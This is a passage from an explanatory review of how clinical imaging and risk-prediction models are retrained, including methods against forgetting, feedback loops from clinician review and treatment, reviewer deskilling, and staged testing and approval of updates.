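total error = error on new cases + Σ (λ ÷ 2) × F(i) × (θ(i) − θ*(i))²

Here θ*(i) is the old value of parameter i, θ(i) is its new value, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. F(i) is the parameter's importance, known as its Fisher information. The developer estimates it by calculating how sensitive the model's predicted probabilities are to the parameter on each old case, then averaging the squares of these sensitivities. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that pulls each parameter back toward its old value and is stiffer for more important parameters.

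In the two-parameter model, the model's answer on the old scanner depends only on a. EWC therefore holds a near 1 and lets b rise freely to 2, which works for both scanners. Suppose instead that the penalty treats both parameters as equally important, with F = 1 and λ = 4. If the error is the squared difference from the right answer, training stops at a = 1.5 and b = 0.5. The model then answers 2 instead of 3 on the new scanner and 1.5 instead of 1 on the old one.

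Kirkpatrick and colleagues found much the same in a network that learned to read handwritten digits, first with the pixels in one scrambled order and then in others. Penalizing changes to all parameters equally reduced forgetting but kept the network from learning the new orders properly. With EWC, it learned the new orders and still read digits in the earlier ones well.

EWC stores two numbers for each parameter and no patient data, but someone has to calculate the importance values while the old cases are still available. These values are approximate. EWC estimates each parameter's importance separately and only for small changes from its old value, so the values can fail to reflect the harm from changing several parameters together or one parameter by a large amount. In the heart MRI experiment, EWC had the highest Canon score of the updating methods, at 0.850, but its GE score fell to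 0.738. A stronger penalty might have preserved more of the GE performance but lowered the Canon score.

### Learning from the old model's answers

Distillation protects the model's answers instead of its parameters. Before the update, the old model gives its answers for the new images, and the developer trains the new version to match both these answers and the experts' labels:

total error = error against the labels + λ × error against the old model's answers

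This method, also known as learning without forgetting, requires a copy of the old model but none of its training data. Its weakness is that the old model may be wrong about the new images. In the two-parameter example, the old model outputs 1 on the new scanner when the correct output is 3. With λ = 1, training would produce an output of 2.

Lenga and colleagues compared distillation, EWC and replay on chest X-rays. They trained a network on a public dataset from the U.S. National Institutes of Health (NIH) and then updated it with X-rays from a Boston hospital. In both cases, software had extracted the labels from radiology reports. The table shows the average AUCs over five runs:

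| | NIH X-rays (old) | Boston X-rays (new) |
|---|---|---|
| Before updating | 0.811 | 0.783 |
| New X-rays only | 0.771 | 0.825 |
| New X-rays and 20% of the old | 0.788 | 0.825 |
| New X-rays and 60% of the old | 0.811 | 0.825 |
| New X-rays and all of the old | 0.819 | 0.826 |
| EWC | 0.794 | 0.819 |
| Distillation | 0.811 | 0.824 |

Again, training on all the data gave the best result on the old data, without any loss on the new data. Distillation preserved performance about as well as replaying 60% of the old X-rays. EWC was worse than distillation on both datasets, though Lenga and colleagues used a simplified version that gives the same penalty to every parameter above an importance threshold and none to the rest.

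The results for individual findings help explain why distillation did so well. Only seven findings had labels in both datasets. Hernia, for example, had no labels in the Boston data. After training on the Boston X-rays alone, the model's AUC for hernia on the old data was 0.61, compared with 0.92 after joint training. For an enlarged heart, which had labels in both datasets, the AUC was about 0.87 either way. The researchers applied distillation only to the seven findings that the Boston labels lacked, so the old model's predictions replaced missing labels and did not conflict with new ones. This raised the AUC for hernia to 0.90.

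Forgetting may therefore be milder when a hospital changes its scanner but continues to label the same findings. The experiment also suggests that if radiologists correct a model only on the findings that interest them, its performance on the others may decline without anyone noticing.

### An external memory with fixed weights

ContextNets avoid retraining by giving a network with fixed parameters access to stored examples. Venkataramani and colleagues trained one on 138 chest X-rays from a tuberculosis dataset to outline lungs. For each new X-ray, the system finds the five most similar X-rays in a memory for that hospital and averages their stored descriptions. It combines this average with the network's own description of the new X-ray to draw the outline. The network learned to use such descriptions during its original training, so adapting it to another hospital only requires filling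 a new memory.

On one new set of chest X-rays, an ordinary network without adaptation had a Dice score of 0.896. ContextNets scored 0.958 with stored descriptions of texture, which need no labels, and 0.965 with added descriptions of lung shape, which need lung outlines for the stored X-rays. Full fine-tuning, which trains all the parameters further on the new set, scored 0.97. With only 50 X-rays in memory, ContextNets still scored about 0.96. On a second set, from a hospital with many cases of dust-related lung disease, ContextNets raised the score from 0.882 to 0.949, compared with 0.97 for fine-tuning.

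These gains may not come entirely from the memory. The network without adaptation had a different design, and Venkataramani and colleagues did not test a ContextNet with its memory empty or filled with X-rays from the wrong hospital. They also did not test the system on the original dataset after adapting it, although a separate memory for each hospital should prevent forgetting if the system always uses the right one.

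A ContextNet with a growing memory is not a locked model, even though its weights never change. If staff add an X-ray that is more similar to a patient's than one of the five the system used before, the average changes, and the same patient may get a different outline. To make ContextNet an adaptive model with testable versions, the developer would have to freeze and number the memory too. A wrong outline in the memory can immediately affect similar patients, but deleting it restores the earlier answers exactly. Deleting a case from a replay memory, by contrast, does not remove what the model has already learned from it.

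### Small modules on a frozen foundation model

Developers increasingly start from a foundation model, which has learned from a large and varied collection of data and can serve many tasks. They can freeze most of it and train only a small addition. The most common way to do this is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds the product of two narrow tables of numbers to a large one:

new weights = W + B × A

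W stays fixed, and training changes only A and B. If W is 1,000 by 1,000, it contains a million numbers. With a rank of 8, B is 1,000 by 8 and A is 8 by 1,000, so training changes 16,000 numbers, or 1.6% as many as W contains.

Freezing W protects the original model, but if developers train the same module on a second domain, the module can forget the first. *Sparse Spectral LoRA* (2026) reports that a model trained through LoRA on one medical dataset, and then on a very different pathology dataset, lost more than 50% of its performance on the first. A design that split the LoRA module into several specialised modules lost only 5%.

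Training few parameters can cause more forgetting than training all of them. *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) taught a language model the content of official clinical guidelines. In the smaller of two training runs, the model's scores on five unrelated tests fell by an average of 6.0 points with LoRA and 1.9 with full fine-tuning. When ordinary web text was mixed in as a substitute for the model's original training data, the drop with full fine-tuning shrank to 1.4 points, but the model learned the guidelines slightly less well.

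Replay can also repair forgetting in LoRA. *GAIN* (2026) reports that storing just 16 text passages from each earlier domain turned an 11.7% deterioration on those domains into a 13.7% improvement for GPT-2 Large, a general language model. But the developer has to know when a new domain begins, which is not always clear in a hospital.

Another option is to train a separate module for each domain and never change it again. In *Few-Shot Continual Learning for 3D Brain MRI with Frozen Foundation Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for two tasks, outlining brain tumours and then estimating age, with 32 labelled scans for each. Full fine-tuning reached a Dice score of 0.80 on tumours, which fell to 0.16 after training on age. With separate modules, the tumour score could not fall, but it was only 0.60 to begin with. The age results are hard to trust because the researchers replaced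 missing ages with 50, and some of the reported errors are less than a day.

Replay failed badly in the experiment. The tumour score fell from 0.79 to 0.01, which was worse than with no protection. Replay normally helps, so the cause may be how the team implemented it. Separate modules also have a drawback, because the system has to choose the right one for each scan, and a new scanner may not match any of them.

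*DK-DDIL*, a 2026 method, keeps a module for each domain and lets later modules reuse part of what earlier ones learned. It does this by blending one of each later module's two tables with the average of the earlier ones. It stores an average description of each diagnosis but no old images. Its final accuracy was 71.5% on skin images from seven sources, arranged roughly in the order in which clinics had collected them. On everyday photographs, its accuracy ranged from 85.9% to 87.2% depending on the order of the domains. A hospital cannot choose the order in which its scanners arrive, so testing only one order may be misleading.

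### A new version of EWC

Order also affects EWC. After each domain, developers commonly add the new importance values to a running total. The values depend on how difficult the domain was, and the total grows with every domain, so a penalty that suits the second may be far too strong for the fifth. In *CADRE*, Jha, Singh and Chudal (2026) tried to correct this in a medical foundation model with a single LoRA module.

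CADRE scales each domain's importance values so that they add up to 1. Before adding them to the running total, it multiplies the old total by at most 0.9, so the total cannot exceed 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10, however many domains are added. CADRE also adjusts λ during training so that the penalty is normally 30% as large as the error on the new cases. A second penalty keeps the model's internal descriptions of 64 training images close to those of the original foundation model. The developer has to keep these images, so the method still requires some stored patient data.

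Jha and colleagues trained the model on breast tissue slides, breast ultrasound and chest X-rays, one after another, with 600 images of each. They measured forgetting as how far accuracy on each earlier type of image fell, on average, from its best value to its final one. Forgetting was 0.084 with LoRA alone, 0.081 with LoRA and ordinary EWC, and 0.011 with CADRE. CADRE also had the highest final accuracy, at 77.5% against 74.6% with LoRA alone.

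The comparison with ordinary EWC rests on only six runs and was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). When the researchers put the ordinary EWC penalty back into CADRE, forgetting rose from 0.009 to 0.038. This supports the new penalty, but 0.038 is still well below 0.081, so other parts of the method must also have helped. One of these is testing the model with an average of its recent parameter values, which smooths out late changes. The study did not include a change of scanner, and its three types of image differ far more than images from two makes of MRI machine do, so it is still unknown how well CADRE would handle ordinary domain shift.

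### No update method is best in general

*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 705 studies, 473 of which made a controlled comparison. It found no consistent ranking of frozen models, small modules, partial updates and full fine-tuning. The best choice varied with the task, the amount of labelled data and the test.

Updating some of a model's layers can improve or worsen its performance, even when the model is the same. In one study in the review, unfreezing the upper layers of RETFound, a foundation model for eye images, raised its AUC from 0.987 to as much as 0.997. In another, updating its last two layers reduced its accuracy from 86.8% to 77.1%. The choice of test data can also affect whether fine-tuning or freezing appears to work better. A fully fine-tuned model and a frozen one performed similarly on brain tumour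 slides from the hospital that supplied the training data, but the frozen one did better on slides from elsewhere.

Phuntsho and colleagues warn that training only a few parameters is not evidence that a model has forgotten less, is better calibrated or will work at other hospitals. Only 24.5% of the studies they reviewed had confirmed validation on independent external data, 1.4% reported on calibration or uncertainty, and none met their criteria for high-strength evidence. Developers therefore cannot reliably choose an update method from the literature alone and have to compare several on the hospital's own old and new cases. Where the data are available, the comparison should include joint retraining as a baseline for measuring how much performance the other methods lose.

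### When the model should forget

All these methods are meant to preserve the model's old answers. This is reasonable when a hospital adds a new scanner alongside an old one, but wrong when the definition of a disease changes. In 2017, for example, U.S. cardiology guidelines lowered the threshold for high blood pressure from 140/90 to 130/80, so a reading of 135/85 now counts as high.

Replaying old cases with their old labels would then give the model contradictory training data. If half of the training cases with a reading of 135/85 carry the old label and half the new one, the model will learn to predict a probability of 50%, which is wrong under both definitions. EWC would penalize changes to the parameters behind the old rule, and distillation would train the model to reproduce the old answers. Measuring backward transfer on the old test labels would also be misleading, because every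 correct change would count as forgetting.

Developers can fix this by relabelling the old cases before using them for training or testing. This is easy if the record contains the blood pressure itself. If the definition depends on how an image looks, an expert may have to reread the old images, and the developer may prefer to discard those that nobody has time to relabel. The rest of the model's behaviour may still need protection. A developer could use distillation for 13 chest findings and leave out the one that doctors have redefined, much as Lenga and colleagues applied it only to some findings.

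Other old behaviour may also not be worth keeping. If a hospital finds that a batch of labels was wrong, it should correct or remove those cases and retrain from a version of the model that was never trained on them. A developer also does not need to preserve performance on a scanner that no clinic still uses.

Software cannot reliably decide which of these situations applies. CADRE includes an optional rule that relaxes the protection of earlier learning when new images look very different from previous ones, though the rule had no measurable effect in the tests. The rule would weaken protection that patients still need if a new scanner produced very different images while the old one remained in use. It would also leave almost all of the protection in place when a diagnostic definition changed but the images did not. Clinicians therefore have to tell the developers which answers have become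 wrong.

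## When human supervision fails to keep retraining safe

Having clinicians check the labels keeps retraining safe only if the labels don't depend on the model. A reviewer may accept the model's mistake, which then becomes a label for the next version to learn. Or a correct warning may lead to treatment that prevents the predicted event, making the warning look like a false alarm.

### How an accepted mistake becomes a label

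Suppose a model reads 1,000 scans and misreads 100. A reviewer who sees its answers corrects 60 of the mistakes, accepts the other 40 and leaves the 900 correct answers alone. The training set then has 960 correct labels and 40 wrong ones, so the reviewer has improved on the model's own answers.

However, all 40 wrong labels agree with the model, so a test that uses the same labels can't detect them. The old model is right 90% of the time but scores 94% on this test. A new version that reproduced every label would score 100%, although it would be right only 96% of the time. A version that read every scan correctly would score 96%, so a developer might reject it.

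What the new version learns depends on which mistakes the reviewer missed. If the 100 misread scans all show the same kind of bleed and the reviewer corrects a random 60, most labels for that kind are right, and the model can learn to recognise it. But if the reviewer corrects 60 obvious bleeds and accepts the model's answer on 40 subtle ones, every label for the subtle kind is wrong. Collecting more labels in the same way would repeat the error.

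The absence of a correction doesn't reliably show that a user agrees with the model's answer. *SURF* (2020), a paper on software that learns from its users' corrections, notes that people don't relabel an answer they agree with, but a busy person may also leave a wrong answer alone. Developers could train only on explicit corrections. In the example, this would remove the 40 wrong labels, but it would also remove the 900 correct answers, so the model would train only on cases it had misread.

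### Readers who see the model's answer first

*From Algorithm to Bedside* describes automation bias as the tendency to defer to a system even when one's own judgement "would have been correct". In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to standard categories of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. In the main set of 40 mammograms, 12 suggestions were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, very experienced radiologists were right 45.5% of the time, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and inexperienced ones 19.8%.

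By this measure, a reviewer who corrects 60 of 100 mistakes is doing well. The experiment may exaggerate the problem because the radiologists first saw ten correct suggestions, which could have built up their trust, and no patient's care depended on their answers. It was a reading study, and nobody trained a model on the results, so it shows that readers can adopt wrong answers but not how many wrong labels would enter a real training set or how much harm they would do. The risk exists wherever clinicians correct a visible output, as they did with VIOLA-AI in Oslo.

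Asking clinicians to review only the cases where the model is unsure would save time but could make the problem worse because, as Zhu points out, confidence estimates become less reliable on unfamiliar images. The system may interrupt a clinician over an unusual scan it has read correctly and let through a confident mistake. Zhu also warns that an update based on a single correction can change the model's answers on other cases, so he values reversible updates over fast ones.

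### What repeated retraining does to the errors

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated repeated retraining with records of 31,269 intensive-care stays in Boston, in which about 10% of the patients died. In their scenario, a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, doctors who trust it provide palliative care instead of treatment, and the patient dies. The false alarm becomes a wrong positive label because of the patient's care, just as it would if a reviewer approved it.

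The researchers set the threshold so that 20% of survivors would trigger a false alarm, and reset it after each update to keep that rate. In one test, the AUC stayed stable while the true false-alarm rate kept rising. In a simplified example of how this can happen, 900 of 1,000 patients would survive with normal treatment. The model raises false alarms for 180 of them, and all 180 are recorded as deaths. The other 720 all scored below the threshold, so to get a 20% false-alarm rate among these recorded survivors, the developer has to lower the threshold until it flags 144 of them.

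With the new threshold, the model would raise false alarms for 180 + 144 = 324 of the next 900 such patients, or 36%. After another update of this kind the rate would be 49%, yet the developer would measure 20% every time. The AUC would not change, because the model would still rank the patients in the same order. This example sets the threshold using only the latest patients. Adam and colleagues also used older data, which slows the increase.

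The example assumes that doctors follow every false alarm and that every such patient dies, which is extreme. This would raise the death rate from 10% to 28%, and a hospital would surely notice. Adam and colleagues call their analysis a worst case, and the false-alarm rate rose more slowly when the simulated clinicians followed the model only some of the time. But if a reviewer wrongly accepts an image label, there may be no unexpected death to reveal the mistake.

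Keeping old data helps here because labels from before the model's release cannot contain its mistakes, which is a different reason than in ordinary replay. In the simulation, updates that used only recent data increased false alarms the most, and updates that included the original training data increased them the least. With one type of model, a version that never received updates eventually did better than one retrained on contaminated labels, although retraining was clearly better when the labels were clean.

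A follow-up paper, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022), examined how design choices affect this process. Large networks performed better than simple models when the labels were clean, but they deteriorated faster at a false-alarm rate of 20% because they could fit the wrong labels more closely. At 10%, model size made no clear difference. Frequent updates did more damage than infrequent ones if developers discarded old data, but not if they kept it.

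The 2022 study also offers some support for human correction. The researchers halved the number of false alarms that became labels in two ways, either by using a stricter threshold or by keeping the original threshold and correcting half of the false alarms at random. The model deteriorated less with the random corrections. But real reviewers don't correct errors at random, and if they tend to miss the same subtle cases as the model, the benefit will be smaller.

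Retraining may worsen a model's bias even as its overall accuracy improves. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) repeatedly retrained a classifier of everyday images, using its own answers as some of the new labels. Over 90 rounds, the training set grew from 50,000 to 500,000 images. Accuracy rose by 2.4% when the model supplied half of the new labels and by 1.6% when it supplied 80%. In both cases, the model's tendency to label too many images as dogs also grew. A medical model could similarly become more accurate on average while increasingly overdiagnosing one condition.

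### Labels that do not depend on the model

The most direct remedy is to have the expert label a case before seeing the model's answer. Adam and colleagues suggest recording the clinician's opinion just before and just after the prediction appears, to measure how much the prediction changed it. They would do this only for a random sample of patients to limit disruption. Developers could then exclude from training the kinds of cases where predictions prove unreliable. Adam and colleagues based this proposal on their simulations and did not test it with clinicians.

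A small blinded sample is useful as a check on the labels from routine review, but it can't replace them. If the reviewer in the earlier example labelled 50 of the 1,000 scans without seeing the model's answers, the sample would contain only about five of the 100 misread scans. The reviewer will make mistakes on blinded scans too, but independently of the model.

A second reader helps only if that reader is also independent. Suppose the model makes 100 mistakes and each of two readers misses 40 of them. If they miss them independently, 16 mistakes will get past both readers on average, and the readers will disagree about another 48, which a third reader can settle. If the same suggestions mislead both readers in the same way, they may accept the same 40.

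Pathology can provide a label that doesn't rely on anyone's reading of the scan. For example, a biopsy can show whether a suspicious area on a mammogram is cancer. But doctors take biopsies only where something looks suspicious. If the model and the radiologist both overlook a cancer, there will be no biopsy, and the scan may enter training labeled as healthy. Biopsy results alone will therefore correct false alarms but not missed cancers, so developers also need follow-up long enough for those cancers to be found.

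Software is a weak substitute for independent labels. Adam and colleagues tested three methods of finding labels that the model had corrupted. The methods worked poorly on income data and no better than chance on credit-risk data. On the intensive-care records, the most effective method tested was a cruder one, dropping every new case that the model had flagged. But Adam and colleagues had found that dropping flagged cases could improve the AUC on these records even without feedback, so the method may not work as well elsewhere.

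### When a correct alarm looks false

The second problem can occur even when the model and the clinician are both right. *Predicting acute kidney injury at hospital re-entry* describes a patient at high risk of kidney injury whose doctor recognises this and gives extra fluids. The kidneys recover or stay healthy, and the training data then link a high-risk history to a good outcome. Neither internal nor external validation can detect this bias. It has misled at least one model, which learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but these patients had received more intensive care.

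Deploying a model adds to the problem because its predictions then guide treatment. Suppose a group of patients has a 20% risk of kidney injury, and doctors treat anyone whose predicted risk is above 15%. If treatment halves the risk, only 10% of the group develop the injury. A developer comparing predictions with outcomes will conclude that the model overestimates risk and recalibrate its prediction for the group to 10%. The group is now below the threshold, so doctors stop treating it, and the injury rate returns to 20%. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) analyses this kind of miscalibration, which arises when developers replace a risk score that already guides treatment.

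The monitoring that prompts an update can also mislead. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* simulated extra treatment for patients flagged by a model. The model's measured AUC fell as the treatment became more frequent or more effective, although the model predicted outcomes without the extra treatment as well as before. A hospital could therefore retrain or abandon a model because it was helping patients. A silent trial, in which clinicians don't see the predictions, won't reveal this problem or the spread of accepted mistakes, because nobody acts on the model's answers.

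### How much specificity a model can lose

In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated retraining with data on 130,000 patients from two hospital systems. In the main experiment, a model predicted deaths among intensive-care patients. They divided the records into ten periods and retrained the model after each one. They set the alarm threshold to detect 90% of deaths. In the mildest scenario, they assumed that 5% of correct alarms prevented a death.

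After one round of retraining, specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27, a relative loss of 38.6%. Among 900 survivors, this would raise the number of false alarms from 504 to about 657. The AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.74. According to HealthDay (2023), the published version of the study reports that specificity fell by 9% to 39% after retraining.

Prevented deaths may not account for all of this loss. The simulation also assumed that doctors would neglect some patients whom the model rated low risk, and changed the outcome to death for 1% of those it had rated correctly. If 100 of 1,000 patients would otherwise die, the model correctly flags 90 of them, and doctors save 5% of those, or four or five patients. The model also correctly rates 396 of the other 900 low risk, and about four of them die from neglect. The two assumptions therefore change about the same number of labels.

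Deaths from neglect may be especially damaging because these patients had looked healthy. To keep detecting 90% of deaths, the model may need a much lower threshold, which causes more false alarms. The results fit this explanation. Over all rounds of retraining, specificity averaged 0.60 when the model had no influence on outcomes and 0.48 when 5% of correct alarms prevented a death. It averaged 0.41 when 50% did, a fairly small further drop for ten times the rate of prevention.

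A model that is never retrained can still make later models perform worse, because acting on its warnings changes the records they are trained on. Vaid and colleagues also simulated a kidney-injury model whose warnings prevented some later deaths, then used the altered records to train a new model to predict death. The new model's specificity was 0.58 instead of 0.63 when 5% of the first model's correct warnings were effective, and 0.54 when half were.

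A study of a working system found a smaller effect. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) followed 100 consecutive alerts from CHARTwatch, a model that warns of deterioration among patients on the medical wards of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto. Clinicians disagreed with 34 of the alerts, and agreement was associated with further action. The researchers used surveys and chart reviews to estimate how often an alert prevented a bad outcome, and then simulated retraining. In the scenario closest to CHARTwatch's actual performance, 10% of correct alerts prevented a bad outcome.

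Each round of retraining changed the AUC by less than 2%, but the losses added up. This evidence is more realistic than a simulation based only on assumed clinician behaviour, though it comes from a conference poster covering one hospital. A small change in AUC can also come with a larger rise in false alarms, as the 2020 simulation showed.

### Records and comparison groups

To correct for prevented outcomes, developers need to know which patients' care the model influenced. Vaid, quoted in Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, recommends that health systems track these patients. A useful record would include the model version, the prediction, who saw it and when, and what treatment followed. Without the time of viewing, a developer could not tell whether a doctor ordered fluids because of the alert or had already ordered them.

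In *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, Hussein, Zink and colleagues (2026) reviewed 29 governance documents and listed recommendations shared by at least two of them, including logging, audits and monitoring for feedback loops. EU law also imposes duties concerning feedback loops. Still, many hospitals may not be ready to keep such records. Hussein and colleagues note that most U.S. hospitals use predictive models, but only about two-thirds check them for accuracy and half for bias.

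No one can tell from records alone what would have happened without the alert. Vaid and colleagues tried two corrections: identifying in the new model's inputs the patients who had received care based on a prediction, and excluding those patients from training. Both mostly restored one measure of accuracy, but neither restored specificity.

Colacci and colleagues instead removed patients who had an alert but no bad outcome, and found that this may reduce the bias, but it also discards a lot of useful data. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without an alert, and the model flags 70 of them along with 180 who would not. If alerts prevent deterioration in seven of the 70, the developer has to remove 187 patients to eliminate seven misleading labels. The other 180 were correctly labeled as false alarms, and the model needs to learn from them.

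A hospital can get cleaner evidence by running the model for everyone but hiding its alerts for a random group, whose outcomes show what happens under usual care. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* explains that a before-and-after comparison can't separate a model's effect from other changes over time, and that randomised evaluations give stronger evidence. But the held-back group has to be large enough. If a hospital held back a tenth of 10,000 patients and 5% of them deteriorated, it would have only 50 cases of deterioration to learn from.

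Hiding alerts is hard to justify once there is good evidence that they save lives. The same paper cites a preliminary result from a randomised trial in which an early warning system reduced deaths by 35.6%. If that effect is real, permanently hiding alerts for some patients would lead to avoidable deaths. A hospital can still learn by introducing the alerts in stages and choosing the first wards at random. Once every ward has the alerts, later updates will have to rely on older outcomes recorded without them or on statistical corrections.

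### Reviewers can lose skill

Relying on AI may also make clinicians worse at finding its mistakes. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI to help doctors find polyps. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the introduction (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648).

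Critics replied that the doctors' workload had also changed. The number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, so tiredness or haste could explain some of the decline. The patients may have differed too, since nobody assigned them to the two periods at random. The study gives reason to suspect a loss of skill but doesn't establish its cause. It also measured how well doctors found adenomas on their own, not how well they supervised a model's retraining.

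If reviewers did lose skill at the same rate, the reviewer who once corrected 60 of 100 mistakes would correct about 47, leaving 53 wrong labels instead of 40. Blinded labels would also become less accurate, because they depend entirely on what the expert can see without help. A hospital could have its clinicians regularly read some cases without AI, which would give them practice and provide blinded labels. It could also compare these readings with later biopsy results to check whether the reviewers' accuracy was falling.

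## Testing an update before release

Training on sound labels may not improve a model, so someone has to test each candidate version before patients depend on it. Testers also have to consider the whole series of releases, because a model can decline over many updates even if each one passes a sensible test.

### Comparing the candidate with the current version

The table uses a hypothetical candidate for release, a retrained model that checks head scans for bleeds. There is no standard way to divide the decisions, so the table shows one workable way. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a 2026 review of earlier reviews, found that guidance on monitoring still does not specify when to act, how often to review a model or who is accountable.

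| Step | Who decides | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Test on stored cases | Manufacturer's testers, who did not train the model | Accuracy on old and new cases, changed answers, subgroup results |
| Silent run | Hospital governance group | Answers on live cases, alert rate, technical failures |
| Approval for use | Governance group and the senior radiologist | All earlier results and a review of the changed cases |
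| Staged release | Senior radiologist at each site | Confirmed errors and complaints among the first patients |
| Return to the old version | Any senior clinician on duty | A limit that everyone agreed on before release |

The testers run both versions on the same stored cases to compare accuracy, retention and changed answers. They should set the pass mark before they see the results. A pass mark usually allows a small loss, up to a limit called the non-inferiority margin. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, propose that a candidate must improve on at least one measure and lose no more than the margin on any other. One of their examples is ContaCT, a product that flags suspected blocked arteries on brain scans with a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 89%. With a margin of five points, a new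 version with 90% sensitivity would pass if its specificity were 85%, but not if it were 82%.

Subgroup results are harder to judge because each subgroup has few cases. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 test patients come from the hospital's oldest scanner, and ten of those have a bleed. One more missed bleed would lower the sensitivity on that scanner by ten percentage points, so the testers may need to collect more cases from it. Requiring every subgroup to pass can also block good updates. If a good update has a 90% chance of passing in each of ten subgroups, and the results are independent, it has about a 35% chance of passing in all of them. The testers could set strict limits for the few groups most at risk and investigate unexpected drops in the others.

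### The silent run

In a silent run, also called shadow mode, the candidate processes live cases but clinicians don't see its answers. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month silent run at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London in 2024. The model predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions, and the researchers compared its predictions with the actual stays. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a silent run in the NHS. Hospital governance teams approved it as a service evaluation, and the results helped the researchers choose the system's settings and prepare its safety documents.

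Testing an update on live cases can reveal faults that stored cases would not, such as a scanner that sends the wrong series of images. It also shows how many alerts to expect. A recall rate of 5% measured on 2,000 live mammograms has a margin of error of about one percentage point. But if eight women in 1,000 have cancer, those mammograms will include only about 16 cancers, too few to compare the sensitivity of two versions.

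Running both versions silently on the same cases can save experts' time, because they need to review only the cases where the versions disagree. If both give the same yes-or-no answer, they are both right or both wrong, so the case can't affect which version is more accurate. Suppose they disagree on 60 of 2,000 scans. An expert reads those 60 without knowing which version gave which answer, and finds the candidate right on 40 and the current version right on 20. The candidate is therefore correct on 20 more scans, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce. The expert still won't know how many of the other 1,940 scans both versions got wrong.

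Even live cases may lack a reliable correct answer. In *The silent trial*, researchers predicted which children had a blocked kidney, and counted a kidney as blocked if the child had surgery. They acknowledge that whether a child has surgery depends partly on families' preferences and surgeons' judgement.

Practice varies widely. According to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, an ethics board should require checks for bias across subgroups, and developers should test difficult inputs, such as scans with severe metal artefacts, before live use. However, *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review that found no formal guidance for silent evaluation in healthcare. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* reports that the international CANAIRI project is developing such guidance, and that its leader would like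 silent trials to become mandatory.

### Approval and staged release

Human approval matters because a score gives all errors of one kind the same weight. If a candidate version finds 12 more tiny bleeds but misses one large bleed that the current version caught, its sensitivity is higher, yet a radiologist may reasonably refuse to use it. The people who approve a version should therefore look at the cases where the answer changed as well as the summary figures.

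The hospital can then introduce the update at one site and keep the old version running in the background. A fault that affects one patient in 500 has a 33% chance of occurring among the first 200 patients and a 95% chance among the first 1,500 or so. A staged release therefore limits the harm from common faults but can't rule out rare ones.

A clinician who sees a dangerous fault should be able to switch back to the previous version immediately, and the governance group can decide later whether to try the update again. Slow decline is harder to notice. With a tolerance of 0.03, the alarm rule that Guan and colleagues describe will miss a loss of 0.01 per release if each new version's own validation score becomes the baseline, so the hospital also needs to compare each version with a fixed reference.

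### Small losses that add up

Suppose a developer approves any update whose AUC is at most 0.02 below the previous version's. Ten updates could then lower the AUC by up to 0.20, such as from 0.90 to 0.70. This worst case is unlikely, because a proper test requires evidence that the loss is smaller than the 0.02 margin and so rarely passes an update with a true loss of 0.02. But if the test measures the difference to within 0.01, an update with a true loss of 0.01 will pass about half the time. Ten such updates, if approved, would lower the AUC by 0.10.

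Repeated testing also gives unacceptable updates more chances to pass by luck. If each has a 5% chance of passing, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of ten will pass.

Feng, Emerson and Simon call this gradual decline bio-creep. The term comes from drug research, where each new drug may only have to be nearly as good as the last. They consider the risk greater for software because companies can change it quickly and easily. A company may also want a cheaper model that uses fewer inputs, or a new version to advertise.

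Comparing every candidate with the original version limits the total loss. If each candidate's AUC must be no more than 0.02 below the original's, the total loss after a hundred updates can be no larger than after one, apart from testing errors. However, this rule doesn't protect improvements. If updates have raised the AUC from 0.80 to 0.88, a candidate at 0.79 would still pass. The original may also have become a poor standard. If its AUC is only 0.65 on a new scanner, a candidate that matches it is no use there, so the hospital also needs to set a minimum score.

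### Six approval policies

Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated a developer who keeps proposing new versions of a yes-or-no model and compared six policies for approving them. Four were simple: never update, approve everything, compare each new version with the original, or compare it with the latest approved one. The margin was 0.05 for both sensitivity and specificity.

The other two policies compare a candidate with every version approved so far, starting with the oldest, and reject it at the first failure. The count policy limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 rounds. This limit is a budget, and each new test uses part of it until the test leaves the window. The ratio policy enlarges the budget whenever a version proves better than the previous benchmark. Approval alone doesn't enlarge it, because a developer could keep gaining approvals by alternating between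 two versions that are each within the margin of the other.

The table gives average sensitivities over 50 runs. The first two columns show the last approved version, and the other two show the average over the whole period.

| Policy | Slow decline | Ups and downs | More training data | Large improvements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.788 | 0.697 | 0.574 | 0.682 |
| Approve everything | – | 0.711 | 0.922 | 0.790 |
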